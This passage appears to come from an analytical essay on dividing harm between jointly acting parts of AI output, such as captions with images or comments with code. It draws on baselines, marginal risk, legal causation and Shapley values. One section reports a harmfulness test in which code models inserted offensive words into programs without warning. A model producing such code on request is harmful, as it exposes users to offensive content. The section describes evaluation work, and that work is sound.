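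The tax function resembles the harder case, since its code changed and its comment stayed the same. But the change to the tax function was correct, while Ulfat and colleagues inserted faults. When they altered both parts, they also made the parts contradict each other, so this experiment too lacks a condition in which both parts change and still match. Detection is also only indirectly related to harm. A model might detect a conflict and follow the wrong part anyway, or miss the conflict and do nothing that depends on it.

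A comment can also influence the code while a model is writing it. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models comments by stronger ones to build on. Comments from correct solutions raised the weaker models' success rate by 17.2%, and comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. This complicates the harm table when one model writes both parts, because deleting the comment afterwards doesn't recover the code the model would have written without it.

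The most realistic test of AI readers uses instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Like comments, these files go stale. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from real projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs with each instruction left stale, corrected or removed. The code was the same in all three conditions.

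Across 732 runs, the agents fixed nearly every bug whichever version they had. The clearest effect came from a command that pointed to a test folder's old location. The agents used that location in 78 of 80 runs, and in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, its first check of the repair ran no tests. Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls (actions such as running a command) with the stale instruction, 5.8 with the corrected one, and 7.8 with no instruction, though the difference between stale and corrected is exploratory.

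No agent corrected an instruction file, so the next agent would have the same problem. Still, the results are fairly reassuring about stale text that the project contradicts. A missing folder produces an error message, and the agent can then search for the new location, but the tax comment produces no error, so an agent that believed it might never find out that it was wrong.

### Offensive words in code

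Some safety tests for code models look for text that would be harmful in any program. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models*, asked five models to make routine edits that would put an offensive word or phrase into a harmless program, for example by renaming a variable. In about 66% of cases, the models produced the offensive code without any warning.

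This is reasonable to test, but it isn't joint harm. A slur is offensive whichever program contains it. If its harm is 50 wherever it appears and the program's is 0, the four entries are 0 for neither part, 0 for the program alone, 50 for the slur alone and 50 for both. The interaction is 50 − 0 − 50 + 0 = 0.

A later test scores the working of the code and its wording together. In *Think Before You Code* (2026), Tan, Wang and Tan describe code as having one channel for the machine and another for human readers. When a model produces code and either leaves out the offensive word or warns about it, its score is

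U × (2.5S + 1.5W).

U is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0.5 if it fails them. S is 1 if the offensive word is absent and 0 if it is present. W is 1 if the model gives a warning and 0 if it doesn't.

The multiplication makes correctness and wording interact in the score, but S depends only on whether a particular word appears. The tax function with its stale comment would pass its tests and contain no offensive word, so without a warning it would score 2.5, the score for correct and safe code. Detecting the harm would require comparing the comment with what the code does.

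### The missing measurements

The studies of mismatched text and code cover different parts of the problem:

| Study | Readers | What varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radmanesh and colleagues | Programmers on eight projects | Nothing, since the data are historical | Bugs introduced |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers | Assertion and comment | Wrong judgements |
| Lam and colleagues | AI models | Text, and separately the code's structure | Wrong predictions |
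| Abdelsalam and colleagues | Four small AI models | Text or code, but not both | Wrong predictions and tests |
| Ulfat and colleagues | Seven AI models | Documentation, code or both | Conflicts noticed |
| Mehtiyev and colleagues | Two AI models working as agents | Instruction | Bugs fixed and effort |

None of these studies provides a complete harm table for a stale comment. Later bugs, the outcome closest to real damage, appear only in the historical data, where cause and effect are hard to separate. The experiments give stronger evidence of cause, but they mostly measure judgements and predictions about short pieces of code.

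A study to fill the gap would pair each version of a function, old and new, with the old comment, the new comment and no comment. It would give each of the six combinations to a separate group of readers, ask them to write code that uses the function, and run that code to count the errors. This should be fairly cheap with AI agents as the readers, because tests can check their work automatically. Human programmers would cost more, and an evaluator couldn't assume that they make the same mistakes as the agents.

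## Choosing what each part is compared with

Removing a part always means putting something in its place. In the tax example, comparing the comment with a rewritten version instead of a blank cut the harm to be explained from 50 errors to zero. Using a blank is also a choice, because viewers may give an uncaptioned picture a meaning of their own, and a black rectangle in place of a picture can look ominous.

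Evaluators can choose from at least five baselines. The table below applies each to the caption in the invented case, where the image and caption together score 60, and the image stays in place throughout. The scores for the neutral, typical, permitted and substitute captions are also invented.

| What replaces the caption | Question it answers | Harm with the image | Caption's but-for contribution |
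|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What would deleting the caption achieve? | 5 | 55 |
| A neutral caption, such as "A building in the evening" | How much harm comes from the caption's meaning? | 6 | 54 |
| A typical caption by the same model | Is this caption worse than the model's usual work? | 20 | 40 |
| The most harmful caption that policy permits with this image | How much harm comes from breaking the policy? | 25 | 35 |
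| The best substitute available elsewhere | What changes for someone who can't get this caption? | 55 | 5 |

Comparing a caption with a blank is suitable for assessing a filter, because a filter deletes the caption. A neutral caption is more suitable in an experiment, so that both groups see a caption and only its meaning differs.

Some parts have a correct version, which can serve as the baseline. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) uses this kind of baseline for financial forecasts. In its simplest example, a model predicts a price of $2 and sales of 16 units, for a total of $32, when the true figures are $1, 10 units and $10. Substituting the true price lowers the forecast to $16, and substituting the true volume instead lowers it to $20. Substituting both removes the error, because true figures are always consistent with each other.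 Correct versions of the parts of the tax function may not be, since the rewritten comment is correct only for the new code.

The typical-output baseline is lenient towards a model whose outputs are usually harmful. If the model's captions for this image usually scored 70, a caption that brought the score to 60 would have a contribution of −10. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, recounts a parallel example from Alastair Norcross, in which a hot-tempered basketball coach chokes someone but would have done something even more violent without his anger-management classes. Compared with what he would otherwise have done, the choking counts as a benefit, a conclusion both philosophers reject.

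A policy baseline has a different weakness, which especially affects joint harm. The caption is harmless alone, so a policy applied to each caption separately permits it. The caption is then its own baseline, so its contribution is 60 − 60 = 0. The image's contribution is zero for the same reason. Either part can have a contribution above zero only if the policy covers combinations.

### A substitute that anyone can get

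The last row of the table covers the case where a similar caption is freely available online. That caption scores 9 alone and 55 with the image. The image's baseline is still a blank.

| | Blank replaces the caption | Free substitute replaces the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Neither original part | 2 | 9 |
| Original image only | 5 | 55 |
| Original caption only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Image's but-for contribution | 50 | 50 |
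| Caption's but-for contribution | 55 | 5 |
| Interaction | 47 | 4 |

The outputs have not changed, but the caption now contributes a tenth as much as the image, when before it contributed slightly more. The interaction has also almost vanished. A grader with a cutoff of 30 would now label the "image only" entry unsafe and would no longer count the pair as joint harm. That entry is high because it includes somebody else's caption, so it doesn't show that the picture is dangerous by itself.

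The image's contribution stays at 50 because removing the image leaves the original caption in both tables. If a similar image were freely available, the image's contribution could shrink too, and both parts might look unimportant even though the pair scores 60.

### When one part shapes the other

So far, removing the image has left the caption unchanged. But if the model drew the image first and then wrote a caption to go with it, an evaluator can either keep that caption or let the model write a new one without the image.

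Call the original caption c and the new one c′. The direct effect of the image is the fall in harm when c stays:

Harm(image, c) − Harm(blank, c) = 60 − 10 = 50.

The total effect also includes the change in the caption. Suppose that without a picture to carry the meaning, the model spells it out in words, and c′ scores 35 alone. The total effect is then

Harm(image, c) − Harm(blank, c′) = 60 − 35 = 25.

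The 25-point difference is the extra harm in the new caption. The difference could also go the other way if the model wrote something bland without the picture. If c′ then scored 3, the total effect would be 57.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, draw the same distinction using a badly designed medical trial in which patients who don't get the treatment receive extra care. Comparing the two groups gives the treatment's total benefit. Correcting for the extra care gives its direct benefit, and people usually mean the direct benefit when they ask how well a treatment works.

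For the image, the right choice depends on the safeguard. A filter that deletes pictures from finished posts leaves the caption alone, so the direct effect predicts the filter's effect. Turning off the model's ability to draw calls for the total effect. To estimate it, the evaluator has to generate many new captions and average their scores, because the model's captions vary. The model wrote the original caption last, so removing it can't change the image, and the caption's direct and total effects are both 55.

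The same applies to a comment that a model wrote first and then used to guide its code. Deleting the comment from the finished file shows only the comment's direct effect.

### Marginal risk

AI developers and regulators use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a system adds beyond what existing tools and systems already allow. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much open models, which anyone can download and run, increase deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. On this view, a model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk, even if the facts are alarming.

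Under Kapoor and colleagues' framework, an evaluator identifies a threat, describes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The evaluator also considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Only one of seven earlier studies of misuse covered all of this. In their own preliminary analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. They made the judgement about vulnerabilities in February 2024, when models were far weaker at hacking.

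The best argument for using marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. If a developer withholds the caption model and everyone switches to the free substitute, the harm falls from 60 to 55. The developer has prevented 5 points of harm, not 55, and users have lost whatever good the model did. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly argues that attending to marginal risk keeps interventions proportionate, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers centre their decisions on it.

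Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well, but that comparisons can still be meaningful. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about organisations that replace an existing process with an AI system. These organisations often don't know how safe the old process was, because many trust it only by convention.

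*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates each step of a scenario without language models, relying heavily on historical rates, and uses the result as a baseline for the same scenario with them. It notes that this comparison works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, because those scenarios have no baseline without AI.

### A rising baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that each new system becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that at first no caption is available for the image, so the harm is 5. One company releases a captioning tool that raises it to 10, a second company's tool raises it to 15, and each later company's tool adds another 5. After eleven releases the harm is 60, but every company can truthfully report that it added only 5. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of such a "boiling frog" scenario.

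*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline might be the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The eleventh captioning tool adds 55 points against the first baseline and 5 against the second. Developers' safety policies don't consistently specify which one they use. The ambiguity goes back at least to Kapoor and colleagues, who allowed comparisons with older technology, closed models or "other relevant reference points".

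Open models make the rise difficult to reverse, because a company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall copies of an open one that people have already downloaded. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore describes deciding whether to release a model openly by comparing it with earlier open releases as a slippery slope.

Two suppliers can also each argue that most of the harm would occur without them because of the other. Suppose one company offers the original caption and another offers the substitute, and users choose the more harmful one they can get. The harm falls from 60 to 55 if only the first company withdraws its caption, stays at 60 if only the second does, and falls to 5 if both do. Together the companies account for 55 points, but their marginal contributions are 5 and 0.

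Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every company liable.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the objection to AI development itself. It imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone and only a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough by then to prevent this. The outcome depends on whichever developer builds such a system first. The total risk is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 89%. With two developers it would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²), or about 86%. Each developer therefore adds just under 3 percentage points, and the three additions sum to less than 9 points out of 89. A comment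 on the post points out that a developer can also make any increase look small by moving at the same pace in smaller steps.

The calculation for the free caption assumes that everyone who can't get the original will use the substitute. Williams and colleagues question this kind of assumption because people may not know which model would help them most or may find it awkward to switch, and because two models can be more useful together than either is alone. If only 40% of people would find the substitute, the average harm without the original caption is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 5 = 25, and the original's contribution rises from 5 to 35. Substitution matters less for accidents such as bad health advice, because the harm grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model.

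A fixed baseline prevents the gradual rise, but it can lead us to blame a system for changes that would have happened anyway. In an example from Norcross, which Eggleston also recounts, a doctor treats a dying patient whose pain is getting worse. The treatment is unpleasant, but the patient suffers less than they would have without it. The patient is worse off than the day before, yet the doctor has clearly helped. Comparing a 2026 model with the tools of 2023 can be unfair in the same way, because much of the difference may come from other models that people would use instead.

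*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a principle from European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. GAMAB also compares a new system with what already exists, but it allows no increase in risk, so the standard can't loosen by 5 points at a time.

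The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as choosing between fixed historical standards and marginal risk, but developers could report both. For the caption, 55 is the harm it does with the image, and 5 is how much of that harm its supplier can prevent alone. A regulator who can act on all suppliers at once needs the larger figure.

Evaluators often lack the measurements for either figure. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

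### What would have happened and what should have happened

A baseline can be factual (what would have happened without the part), as with a free substitute, or normative (what should have happened), as with a permitted caption. Philosophers have debated which kind to use as part of the wider problem of defining harm.

Most of them start from the counterfactual comparative account. As Carlson (2018) states it, an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off on balance had it not occurred. Richens and colleagues turn this into a measure by choosing a default action to compare with. If U is how well off the person actually is and U* is how well off they would have been under the default action, the harm is the expected value of

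max(0, U* − U).

The maximum keeps benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. In both cases 20% of patients die. Compared with no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, while the second has a harm of 0.1 because half of the patients it kills would otherwise have lived.

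A harm table built from averages can hide the same difference. If a comment saves ten programmers from a mistake and leads ten others into one, the average error rate stays the same, so the comment's but-for contribution is zero. The harm is hard to detect because nobody can observe the same programmer reading the code for the first time both with and without the comment. Richens and colleagues use a causal model to fill in the missing outcomes.

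The counterfactual account also has trouble with backup causes. In one of Richens and colleagues' cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. Bob is better off than he would have been without Alice's theft, so the theft's total harm is zero. But if we assume that Eve still wouldn't have stolen from him, Bob would have kept his dollar, so the direct harm is $1. Richens and colleagues think the direct harm is the relevant one here, though they prefer the total harm in a second case with the same causal structure, in which Alice kills a captive quickly to spare him from torture.

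The supplier of the original caption can make much the same defence as Alice, that someone else would have supplied a caption. If we assume the rival would have stepped in, the supplier's contribution is 5. If we assume the rival would have done what it actually did, and not supplied the caption for this post, the contribution is 55. The causal facts are the same in both calculations, so they don't determine which one to use.

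Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build the normative element into the definition by comparing the outcome with a default utility, the level of well-being that someone is entitled to expect. An event harms a person if it causes an outcome below this level and an alternative would have led to something better. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but merely fails to provide a benefit in a country where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure is the same in both cases, and only the default differs.

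Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action. They describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that causes a severe and very rare allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor did so, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison, and that here it should be no treatment. They object in turn to measuring harm against a default utility, because if Alice steals Bob's money and Eve then reimburses him, Bob ends up at his default level and the theft counts as harmless. A default utility resembles the cutoff graders use to label a pair safe. With a cutoff of 30, no component would be blamed for raising the harm from 2 to 29.

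A baseline also depends on which alternatives the evaluator considers. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that hits a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse collision. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, the manufacturer can argue that the injury was justified. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. Similarly, a developer could defend a caption as better than the model's next most likely caption, while a critic could compare it with a refusal.

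The most demanding baseline compares what each party did with the best it could have done. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars that reach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking by the first car would have cut the chance of a crash from 100% to 20%, and braking by the second would have cut it to 60%, so their but-for contributions are 0.8 and 0.4. The car that was better able to stop contributes more. This standard would attribute more of the harm to a model that could easily have written a harmless caption than to one that could barely write captions at all.

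Norcross concludes that an act is harmful only in comparison with some alternative, and that the conversation determines which alternative is relevant. Eggleston objects that a person could then correctly call an act harmful one day and deny it the next, with no change in the facts. Evaluators can have the same problem if they don't name the baseline, because they could correctly report either that a caption contributed 55 points or that it contributed 5.

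## Necessity tests and why their shares exceed the total

Once an evaluator has named a baseline, they can calculate a part's but-for contribution with one subtraction. Courts use a yes-or-no version of the same test, in which conduct caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. As with the arsonists' matches, two causes both pass the test if both were needed, but neither passes if each would have been enough on its own.

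### The but-for test in court

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned a man who died after taking several drugs, including heroin he bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" a drug the defendant distributed. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether the man would have lived without it. The Court decided that a contribution wasn't enough and reversed Burrage's conviction on that charge.

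The opinion illustrates the test with baseball. If a team wins 1–0 on a home run, the victory resulted from the home run. Skilful pitching and the coach's decision to put that batter in the lineup were also necessary. In a 5–2 win, the same home run would not be a but-for cause. The home run and the pitching in the 1–0 game follow the AND pattern, so each has a but-for value of 1 for a single victory.

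The government had wanted to count any drug that contributed to a death. The Court objected that nobody could say how large the contribution had to be, and asked whether making the death 5% more likely would qualify. Civil courts have used a similarly loose test, under which conduct counts as a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This test appeared in the 1939 and 1965 versions of the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs (Garmisa, 2021). The third version dropped it in 2010, and the highest court in Massachusetts found the reasons persuasive and adopted the but-for test in most cases.

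The legal test needs a baseline too. Lando and Schweizer explain in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) that courts usually compare careless conduct with careful conduct, rather than with doing nothing. Suppose the owner of a cricket ground builds a nine-foot wall where due care requires ten feet, and a ball flies over at eleven feet and causes damage. The owner's carelessness didn't cause the damage, because the ball would have cleared a ten-foot wall.

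In another of their examples, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution, but one emits 15 and the other 25. The damage is the square of the total, 40² = 1,600. If only the first firm had kept to its limit, the damage would have been 35² = 1,225, so its but-for contribution is 375. If only the second had, the damage would have been 25² = 625, so its contribution is 975. These contributions total 1,350, although the damage would have fallen by only 1,200 if both firms had kept to their limits. With zero emissions as the baseline, the contributions are 975 and 1,375, which total 2,350 and exceed the entire damage of 1,600.

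### Two fires

In *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1927), sparks from a railway's locomotive started one fire, and a second fire of unknown origin joined it 940 feet from the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed the property, so each has a but-for value of 0. The court still made the railway pay for the whole loss. Otherwise, it reasoned, each of two wrongdoers could use the other's fire as a defence, and the innocent owner would bear the loss.

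The Wisconsin judges would have excused the railway if the second fire had started naturally, for example from lightning. The Minnesota Supreme Court had been unwilling to adopt that exception in the Anderson case (146 Minn. 430, 1920). The exception seems to concern fairness more than causation, since the railway's fire did the same thing whatever started the other one.

Under a special rule in the current Restatement, if several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) traces this rule to Anderson.

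An evaluator who removes parts one at a time can make the mistake this rule is meant to prevent. When a picture and its caption carry the same hateful slogan, deleting either one seems to leave the harm unchanged, so the evaluator would conclude that neither part matters. Deleting both would reveal the mistake, which is one reason to measure the "neither" entry instead of assuming its value.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

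The rule for two sufficient causes doesn't cover every case in which the but-for test fails. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses an example from the Restatement in which three people lean on a parked car and it rolls down a mountain. Any two of them could have moved the car, but none could have moved it alone, so no single push was necessary or sufficient.

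Under the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", all three people are causes. The legal scholars Hart and Honoré proposed the test, and Richard Wright developed it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes an event as a cause if it belongs to a set of events that actually happened and were together sufficient for the harm, and the set would not be sufficient without it.

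Any two of the pushes form a sufficient set, and each of the two is necessary to it. Each of the two fires passes because it is a sufficient set by itself. If a harm requires two parts, the sufficient set contains both, and both pass. Both parts therefore count as causes in the AND case and in the OR case, as most people expect.

Halpern's main objection is that the test doesn't define "sufficient". In one case he discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for a death, so the test would count Claire's poisoning as a cause, although only the shot killed Pamela. Halpern thinks the solution is an explicit causal model with a variable for whether Pamela was alive when the poison took effect.

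A harm table can't show this distinction either. Suppose a code comment and a separate manual contain the same false claim about a function, and either alone would mislead a programmer. The table has the OR pattern whether the programmer read both or stopped after the comment. If she stopped after the comment, the manual did no damage, but an evaluator would need a record of what she read to know this.

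### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test says whether something is a cause but not how much it matters. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause a degree of responsibility of

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every winning vote was already decisive, so k = 0 and each voter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

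When a harm requires both of two parts, k is 0 for each, so each has a value of 1. With the two fires, one fire has to be absent before the other becomes decisive, so k is 1 for each and each has a value of ½. The table below also includes the car and a pollution case from Ferey and Dehez, in which three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of poison into a salmon pond and a total above 75 units kills the fish.

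| Case | But-for values | Sum | NESS causes | Degrees of responsibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, both needed | 1, 1 | 2 | Both | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Two fires, either enough | 0, 0 | 0 | Both | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Three people, any two enough | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | All three | ½, ½, ½ | 1½ |
| Three firms and a pond | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | All three | 1, ½, ½ | 2 |
| Vote of 11–0 | 0 each | 0 | All eleven | 1/6 each | 11/6 |

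The but-for values for the pond sum to 1 only because they attribute all the harm to the first firm, whose 50 units alone would have killed no fish. Shares can therefore have the correct total and still divide the harm badly. The degree of responsibility gives a more reasonable division here, but it still overcounts when every part is needed. If ten pictures tell a harmful story only as a complete set, each picture gets a full share and the total is 10.

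Chockler and Halpern's measure also depends on how finely we describe the causes. Halpern imagines one voter who controls 8 votes and another who controls 3, both supporting the winner. If each must vote as a block, the second voter isn't a cause, because the first voter's 8 votes are a majority of the 11. If the first voter could have split the votes 4–4, the second voter's 3 would have been decisive, so the second voter's responsibility rises from 0 to ½. A caption's responsibility could also change if evaluators could remove a phrase instead of the whole caption. Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests alternatives, such as halving the responsibility for each change needed.

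Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. To account for knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should expect to have, given their beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullet. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

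A court might also ask what the person should have believed. Suppose a company writes captions without seeing the images, and should have expected a 20% chance that a given caption would be paired with an image that makes it dangerous. If the harm requires both the caption and the image, the company's degree of blame is 0.2, even if the caption did end up with such an image.

### Asbestos and smoking

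Epidemiologists apply the but-for test to death rates. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979), in *Asbestos Exposure*, studied death rates from lung cancer among asbestos workers and a comparison group, with and without a history of smoking. VCU's *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure*, a page from Virginia Commonwealth University, gives the deaths per 100,000 man-years, adjusted for age:

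| | No history of smoking | History of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos exposure | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos exposure | 58 | 602 |

If the men with both exposures had never smoked, their rate would have been 58 instead of 602, or 544 fewer deaths (90%). If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, the rate would have been 123, or 479 fewer deaths (80%). These attributable fractions add up to 170%, although removing both exposures would have prevented only 591 of the 602 deaths (98%). The calculation assumes that the four groups were otherwise similar. The smoking figure is for never having smoked, and quitting would prevent fewer deaths.

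The interaction is 602 − 58 − 123 + 11 = 432 deaths, or 72% of the total. Both fractions include these deaths, so their sum exceeds 98% by 72 points.

The interaction of 432 may understate the number of deaths that required both exposures, because some men might have died of lung cancer after either exposure alone, just as either of the two fires could have destroyed the property. Each such death adds one to both single-exposure rates and so lowers the interaction by one. If neither exposure ever protects anyone, the interaction equals the deaths that required both exposures minus the deaths that either would have caused. Asbestos alone adds only 47 deaths, so either exposure would have caused at most 47, and between 432 and 479 required both. Average scores in a harm table are ambiguous in the same way. An interaction of zero could mean that the parts work separately, or that they follow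 the AND pattern for some readers and the OR pattern for equally many others.

Attributable fractions also depend on how often the exposures occur together. Suppose one man in ten works with asbestos and half the men smoke, whether or not they work with asbestos. With the published rates, the average is about 93 deaths. Removing asbestos would prevent 28% of them and removing smoking would prevent 83%, which total 111%. The overlap is smaller than before because most smokers in this population are not exposed to asbestos. Similarly, a caption's contribution to the harm from all of a model's posts depends on how often the caption appears with a dangerous image.

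### When a total above 100% is an error

Fractions that sum to 170% are valid if the question is what would prevent the deaths. Most of the deaths could have been prevented in two ways, and each fraction correctly gives the effect of removing one exposure while the other stays. Adding the fractions would be a mistake, as it would be for the campaigns against smoking and betel quid.

Shares that sum to more than 100% are an error if the question is how to divide one bill. Suppose a tobacco company and an asbestos company together owe $100 million for the deaths of men exposed to both. Charging the tobacco company 90% and the asbestos company 80% would collect $170 million. The obvious fix is to scale the shares down until they sum to 100%, so the tobacco company pays about $53 million and the asbestos company about $47 million.

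Scaling gives a plausible answer here, but it fails for the two fires because both but-for values are zero. The formula from Hu and colleagues makes each party's responsibility proportional to its but-for contribution, so two companies that each did enough to cause the harm on its own would bear no responsibility, and institutions would bear it all. In the pond case, scaling changes nothing, and the first firm still pays for everything.

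When liability is meant to deter carelessness, shares that total more than 100% can be acceptable, but a total below 100% can weaken deterrence. Lando and Schweizer imagine two firms that can pollute a river. If both pollute, 100 fish die, and if only one does, 70 die. Each fish is worth 1, and each firm can prevent its pollution for 49. When both pollute, each firm's but-for liability is only 100 − 70 = 30. A firm that expects the other to pollute will therefore pay 30 rather than spend 49 on prevention, so both may pollute.

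Lando and Schweizer prove that this can't happen if the firms' liabilities always add up to at least the whole loss. But-for liabilities meet this condition when the causes reinforce each other, so they give the right incentives even if they add up to more than the loss. This weakens the objection that but-for penalties used to retrain models add up to more than the harm. But the result may not carry over to training, because a model doesn't weigh the cost of precautions against a fine as a firm does.

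### How courts divide the bill

Under joint and several liability, courts can treat each wrongdoer as a full cause of the loss. The victim can collect the whole amount from any one of them, but only once. A but-for value of 1 for each of two defendants then means that each is liable for the full amount, but it doesn't determine how they should finally divide the loss between them.

Under New Jersey common law, the defendant the victim chose could not make the others contribute, according to a case summary from the New Jersey Courts. A 1952 statute let a defendant who had paid more than an equal share recover the excess from the others. Equal shares add up to the total and are easy to calculate, but they treat a firm that poured 50 units into the pond the same as one that poured 30.

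The third Restatement first divides damages by causation as far as the evidence allows, then divides any part that several people caused together according to their responsibility. If one driver breaks a pedestrian's arm and another later breaks her leg, each driver pays for the injury they caused and the second step is unnecessary. If the two cars hit her at once and cause a single injury, the damages can't be divided by causation, so the court has to compare how badly each driver behaved.

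According to Lando and Schweizer, the victim has to prove only that a defendant's negligence caused some of the damage. The defendant must then provide evidence for dividing the damage, or be treated as having caused all of it. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to measure the harm table themselves, since a company without one would have no basis for claiming that its component caused only some of the harm.

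For the invented image and caption, the first step would assign 3 points to the image's maker and 8 to the caption's, leaving the 47 points of interaction for the second step. The harm table doesn't show how careless either company was, so it can't be used to divide those 47 points. A court might assign most of them to a company that ignored warnings about its captions, even though the image was just as necessary.

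The American Law Institute lists five possible rules for harm that causation can't divide. They are joint and several liability, purely several liability (under which each defendant pays only its own percentage), joint and several liability with reallocation, and two hybrids that depend on the defendant's percentage of responsibility or on the type of damages. The choice matters most when a defendant can't pay. Suppose two companies are 60% and 40% responsible for a $1 million loss, and the first is bankrupt. The victim gets $400,000 from the second company under several liability, or the full $1 million under joint and several liability.

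If both companies can pay, a defendant who has covered the whole loss can seek reimbursement from the other. Ferey and Dehez propose the Shapley value as a benchmark for how much the other should repay.

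## The Shapley value, which averages over orders

In the invented case, standalone contributions add up to less than the total harm, and but-for contributions add up to more. A standalone contribution is the harm a part adds when it comes first, and a but-for contribution is the harm it adds when it comes last. The Shapley value averages the harm a part adds over every possible order. An image and a caption can be combined in only two orders.

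| Order | Image adds | Caption adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image first | 5 − 2 = 3 | 60 − 5 = 55 | 58 |
| Caption first | 60 − 10 = 50 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 58 |
| Average | 26.5 | 31.5 | 58 |

Both orders start at 2 and end at 60, so the additions in each row sum to 58, and the averages do too.

For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

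where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With two parts, S is either empty or contains the other part, and each proportion is ½.

The shares depend on the baseline because it determines the entries in the harm table. With the free substitute caption as the baseline, the four entries are 9, 55, 10 and 60. The image then adds 46 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 48. The caption adds 1 or 5, so its share is 3. These shares sum to 51 because 9 of the 60 points would occur without either original part. The caption's portion of the attributed harm falls from 54% to 6%.

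### Four conditions that allow only one rule

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way to work out what each player could expect from a cooperative game. He proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, which for harm amount to the following:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the harm to be explained.
- Symmetry: two parts that add the same harm to every combination get equal shares.
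- Null player: a part that never changes the harm gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the harm is the sum of two separate harms, a part's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the two.

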